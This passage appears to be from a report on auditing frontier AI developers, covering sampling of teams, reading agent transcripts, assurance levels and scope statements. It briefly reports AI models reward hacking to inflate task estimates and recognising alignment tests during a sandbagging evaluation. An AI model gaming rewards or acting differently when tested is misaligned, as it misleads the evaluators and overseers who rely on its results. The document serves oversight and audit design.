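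Reading transcripts of agents' work is probably the best way to cover many teams with little effort. If the observer draws them at random from the servers' records of every agent launched, each team appears in proportion to how many agents it uses. The observer can also see directly from these records which agents ran without a monitor, so a day spent on them could reveal more about that deficiency than 18 visits.

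Reading transcripts can also change how evaluators interpret a result. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends reviewing samples for such problems in every assessment.

Transcripts from tests may not resemble ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, 52 per cent of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised a test of its alignment. The observer should therefore sample mainly from agents doing real work. A random sample will probably miss very rare behaviour, and AI systems that help read the transcripts can overlook or invent details, as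 they did in the Hugging Face investigation. Transcripts also contain little information about people; for example, they may show that an alarm went off but not why an engineer ignored it.

### Using several observers at once

A developer may find it easier to admit several specialists than to give one observer access to everything. The specialists can combine their findings if each covers a different part of the same list of teams and they use comparable criteria. For example, three observers who each visited a different six of the 18 teams could pool their results as if one person had made all the visits. OpenAI's four assessors could not pool their results this way because each has a different question.

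Sending two observers to the same team helps if they tend to overlook different things. Suppose each has a chance *q* of overlooking a fault, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their oversights. Then

chance that both overlook it = *q*² + φ*q*(1 − *q*)

If two observers each have a 50 per cent chance (*q*) of missing a fault, and their misses are independent, both will miss it 25 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 37.5 per cent. If they always miss the same faults, it is 50 per cent, and the second observer adds nothing.

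Observers can estimate how many faults they have missed by working separately and then comparing their lists. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second observer found half of the faults that the first did. If the second observer also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. This assumes that what one observer misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If neither knows how to recognise a certain kind of fault, their lists will match closely and the estimate will be too low.

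Outsiders can share blind spots if they all choose teams from the same incomplete list, interview the same approved employees or use the same AI model to read transcripts. They can also share them if they learned the work at the same few organisations.

Evaluators can cover more if some of them use different methods from the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing the model by independent methods. An evaluator who repeats a developer's biology test may find mistakes in the scoring. One who reviews the test's design may notice that it measures general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. But they might both miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for, and an evaluator with a different method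 has the best chance of finding it.

Someone also has to combine the findings. A lead observer who read the reports on two careful teams could notice, for example, that one team's long-running agents rely on a monitor that the other designed for short conversations. Brundage and colleagues have a lead auditor coordinate the specialists. At their highest level, they also want several audit teams with no shared dependencies to verify the results. Observers could get some of the benefits of both coordination and independence by pooling their notes only after each has written down their own findings.

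### Cost, secrecy and the burden on staff

At two weeks each, the 18 visits would take 36 weeks of observers' time, or about three months for three observers. Checking the list, tracing models and reading transcripts would take longer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level, which lasts months and includes interviews with staff in several departments, might cost $1 million or more. An airline's audit usually takes 6 to 12 months from planning to final report, even though each observer watches only 10 to 15 flights.

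An observer who moves between teams also learns more secrets than one who stays with one team, which makes a leak more damaging. The developer could reduce this risk by giving each team a number and disclosing only its risk group until the draw. The observer would then learn the details of 18 teams instead of 40. But somebody independent would still have to check the full list, or the developer could leave out a team unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects the secret better, but the observer has to trust that it leaves out nothing important.

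METR's access at Anthropic may be wide enough to try parts of this design. The assessors at OpenAI would need new agreements, because the subjects they now assess are too narrow.

Observation also takes staff time. According to Ehlers and colleagues, Danish doctors complained that preparing for inspections took them away from patients and produced too much paperwork. Observers at a developer can limit this burden by using existing records instead of asking teams to write new documents.

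They can also spread the visits to low-risk teams over several years. If the observer visited four in the first year and four others in the second, the chance of including at least one of four deficient teams would rise from 62 to 90 per cent, as long as the same teams stayed deficient. The eight high-risk teams would still be visited every year, so they would bear most of the burden. Software could reduce it by continuously checking that their monitors are running, which would leave the observer more time to find out whether anyone responds to the alarms.

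## What may a report based on narrow access claim?

Even a good plan leaves some teams unvisited, so the observer has to state how much can be concluded from the visits. Financial auditors have standard phrases for telling readers how thoroughly they checked and what they could not examine.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers subjects other than past accounts, such as whether a company obeys a particular law, and defines two levels of assurance.

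To give *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects". For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk, and may examine fewer items and rely more on asking staff. The auditor then concludes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company broke the law.

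The second phrase is stronger evidence when the observer has searched more widely, but an observer who found nothing could truthfully use it after a narrow search or a wide one. At the invented developer, an observer who visited one random team would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, and one who visited 21 would have a 4 per cent chance.

The IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The auditor must also plan enough work to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. One good visit would probably not meet that requirement, because it barely changes a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw.

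### When part of the organisation is closed

A *scope limitation* is a part of the target population, or of the evidence, that the auditor could not examine. IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the edition from South Africa's audit regulator, contains the international rules on how a scope limitation affects an opinion about a company's accounts. Other regulators maintain national versions, including FRC's *ISA (UK) 705* (2025) and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

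An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material error gives an unqualified opinion. Otherwise, the opinion depends on the kind of problem and how far its effects could spread.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

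In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a named matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items or if those items could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts.

If a developer refused access to 22 of its 40 teams, a report on the whole company would need a disclaimer of opinion. An adverse opinion would be wrong, because lack of access to a team is not evidence that the team is careless. If the developer refused access only to the team that builds a spelling tool, a qualified opinion would be enough.

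The team that guards the model weights is also only one of 40. But a theft of the weights would defeat all the company's filters, so the possible effects would extend beyond that team, and a disclaimer seems right. IRBA's sample reports include a disclaimer caused by missing evidence about a single element of the accounts.

An unvisited team is not always a scope limitation. If the observer could have visited any of the 40 teams and chose 18 at random, the sample provides evidence about the other 22. There is also no limitation if the observer can get enough evidence another way, such as from server records.

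When managers limit an auditor's access, the auditor first asks them to lift the limit. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for other evidence. If the gap in evidence could still have pervasive effects, the auditor withdraws or, where that isn't practicable, disclaims an opinion. If an evaluator quietly withdrew from assessing an AI developer, the public would learn nothing, so a published disclaimer would be more useful.

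An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one item in the same report, because IRBA considers the two contradictory. The auditor can, however, examine that item in a separate engagement. An engagement limited in this way would also suit most embedded observers. An observer who agrees to assess one training run and sees all of it has no scope limitation and can give a clean opinion on that run. The report's title should name the run rather than the company.

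### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers. At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust and allow for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | Time and access | Scope | Reliance on company statements | Protection against deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Usually one AI system | Heavy | Little or none |
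| 2: moderate | Months; deeper access to models, internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Mostly direct evidence, but auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them | Can catch cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any system or decision | In principle, everything the company does | Auditors verify all important claims directly | Can catch most concealment |
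| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Everything, including computing hardware | Auditors assume the company may try to cheat | Can catch all but entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1, but acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

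Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the paper was written in January 2026. It said level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Even at level 3, a reader who believed the company would cheat at every opportunity would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. Level 4 is for such readers, and the paper compares it to checking that countries obey an arms control treaty.

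### Can one scale show both depth and breadth?

The four levels combine an audit's depth and breadth into a single scale. Brundage and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a deep study of one system can still lead to an abstraction error about the company. The single scale works reasonably well for audits of whole companies.

It works less well for an embedded observer. Suppose an observer can examine every log, message and decision in one of the 40 teams. The access resembles level 3, but the coverage is closer to level 1. If the report said "level 3", readers would probably think the observer had examined the whole company, and "level 1" would hide how good the evidence about that team is.

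Completed assessments are just as hard to rank by level. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had nearly complete records of one incident, while the AI Safety Index covers eight whole companies in much less depth.

The IAASB allows auditors to give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. An observer could give reasonable assurance that a developer's release board reviewed every model, limited assurance that engineers respond to alarms, and no conclusion on how well it protects its weights. Separate conclusions are harder to misread than a single number, but insurers and customers would find them harder to compare across companies. A label such as "level 2, 21 of 40 teams" would keep much of the simplicity of a single number and still show how much of the company the report covers.

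### What a scope statement should contain

ISED, a Canadian government department, says in its post *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should share enough for readers to interpret the results and judge an evaluation's quality and limits. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors explain each exclusion. An auditor may have left out a team because it was irrelevant, because time ran out or because the company refused access, and readers should draw different conclusions in each case.

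For the invented developer, a scope statement could cover six points:

- The target population: "We assessed all 40 technical teams on the developer's list of 1 March, which we checked against payroll. The list excludes contractors."
- How the observer chose the teams: "We drew 21 teams at random. The developer had no say in the draw."
- Refusals: "The developer let us visit all 21 teams but did not let us read managers' messages. It cited legal privilege."
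- Redactions: "The developer removed four pages about its computing hardware from this report. They do not affect our conclusion."
- Dates: "We visited the teams between 1 March and 31 July."
- Changes that would end the report's validity: "Our conclusion lapses if the developer replaces the software that launches agents, or buys another company."

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite the international standard on modified opinions as a precedent. But that standard is milder than the phrase suggests. An auditor who is refused access may have to reconsider the risk of fraud, but does not conclude that the hidden accounts are wrong. Readers can reasonably become more suspicious of a developer that gives no good reason for refusing, but treating every refusal as proof of bad practice would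 be unfair to a developer with real secrets.

A report should list every redaction. METR's report on four developers left some redactions unmentioned, so readers could not tell how much was missing. Listing the subject and length of every removed passage would usually reveal no secrets.

The last point on the list is the hardest to write. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and route to users it depends on, and to expire automatically after a material change. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If every small update cancelled the certificate, it would rarely be valid, but a developer could switch off a monitor and stay certified if only a new flagship model cancelled it.

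### Rewriting one claim

An observer who reports that "the company follows its safety policy" has not shown that the policy is any good. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish reviews of compliance, which check whether a company does what its policy requires, from reviews of adequacy, which check whether that is enough to control the risk.

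The claim is also too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues discuss, as one option, translating the policy into specific controls and checking each one. For example, the policy might require a monitor on every agent that can reach the internet. The observer's access determines what they can say about this rule.

An observer with access to one team could write: "From March to May, the team that the developer chose for us ran a monitor on all 340 of its internet-connected agents. We did not examine the other 39 teams, so we draw no conclusion about them."

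A random sample of teams can support a claim about the whole company, such as: "We drew 21 of the developer's 40 teams at random, and all 21 had monitors on their internet-connected agents when we visited. If we overlooked nothing, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than three of the 40 teams run such agents without monitors." The limit is three because the chance that the sample would miss every deficient team is about 10 per cent if there are three and 4 per cent if there are four.

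If the observer had records from the whole organisation and could interview staff, they could write: "Server records show that the developer launched 2.1 million internet-connected agents from March to May, and that 630 of them ran without a monitor. We interviewed 40 staff, one chosen at random from each team. Six said that colleagues had left alarms unanswered."

The report based on the widest access is the least flattering, although all three could describe the same company. The observer must still decide whether the 630 exceptions are material. The company may have followed its rule in all material respects if they were all harmless experiments, but it did not if one of them could open the model weights.

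An observer who has seen only published policies and organisation charts could claim much less than any of these, perhaps that the company has a monitoring rule and has made somebody responsible for it.

### How press releases and headlines drop the limits

A careful conclusion often has two parts, and a company can quote the one it prefers and omit the other. The headline "METR agrees that risk is very low" would have been accurate for METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic, but it would have left out the review's main criticism, that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish this.

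Companies can also announce a review while publishing little or nothing of what it found. In the least demanding approach that Homewood and colleagues describe, a company says publicly only that a review took place. In a more ambitious one, it publishes the overall result but shows the summary report only to selected outsiders. Readers of either announcement could easily assume that the reviewer had examined the whole company and approved of it.

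The IAASB's auditing standards offer some protection, because they require auditors to read the rest of any document that contains their report and tell the company about any material inconsistency. A separate press release or social media post would fall outside this rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of the audit report if the auditor attests that the summary is fair. An agreement with an evaluator could extend this attestation to press releases.

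Evaluators can also state a conclusion and its limits in the same sentence, so that the limits are hard to drop when someone quotes it. For a qualified opinion, IRBA requires "except for" in the opinion itself and rules out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. Similarly, an evaluator can write "21 of 40 teams monitored their agents" instead of writing "the company monitors its agents" and putting the limit in a footnote, which a journalist may never read.

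### Is a heavily qualified report any use?

A conclusion surrounded by ten pages of caveats may be little help to an investor deciding whether to buy shares or a regulator deciding whether to intervene. Readers also stop noticing caveats that appear in every report, so they may skip the one that matters. IRBA asks auditors to keep the form and content of their reports consistent, partly so that readers can spot unusual circumstances.

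Readers may learn less from a disclaimer about an AI developer than from one in a financial audit, where disclaimers are rare enough to alarm investors. If nearly every observer of an AI developer had to disclaim an opinion on the whole company, readers could not use disclaimers to tell a secretive developer from an open one.

But leaving out the limits is worse. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. A regulator who reads that "the company is safe" may stop asking questions, while a vague report at least shows that the matter is still open. The company also has less reason to grant wider access once it has the headline it wanted.

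The choice is less stark if the observer uses the limits on access to narrow the claim instead of adding them afterwards. If the observer writes "We could not visit the team that guards the model weights" rather than "Our work had certain limitations", a regulator will know which team to ask about.
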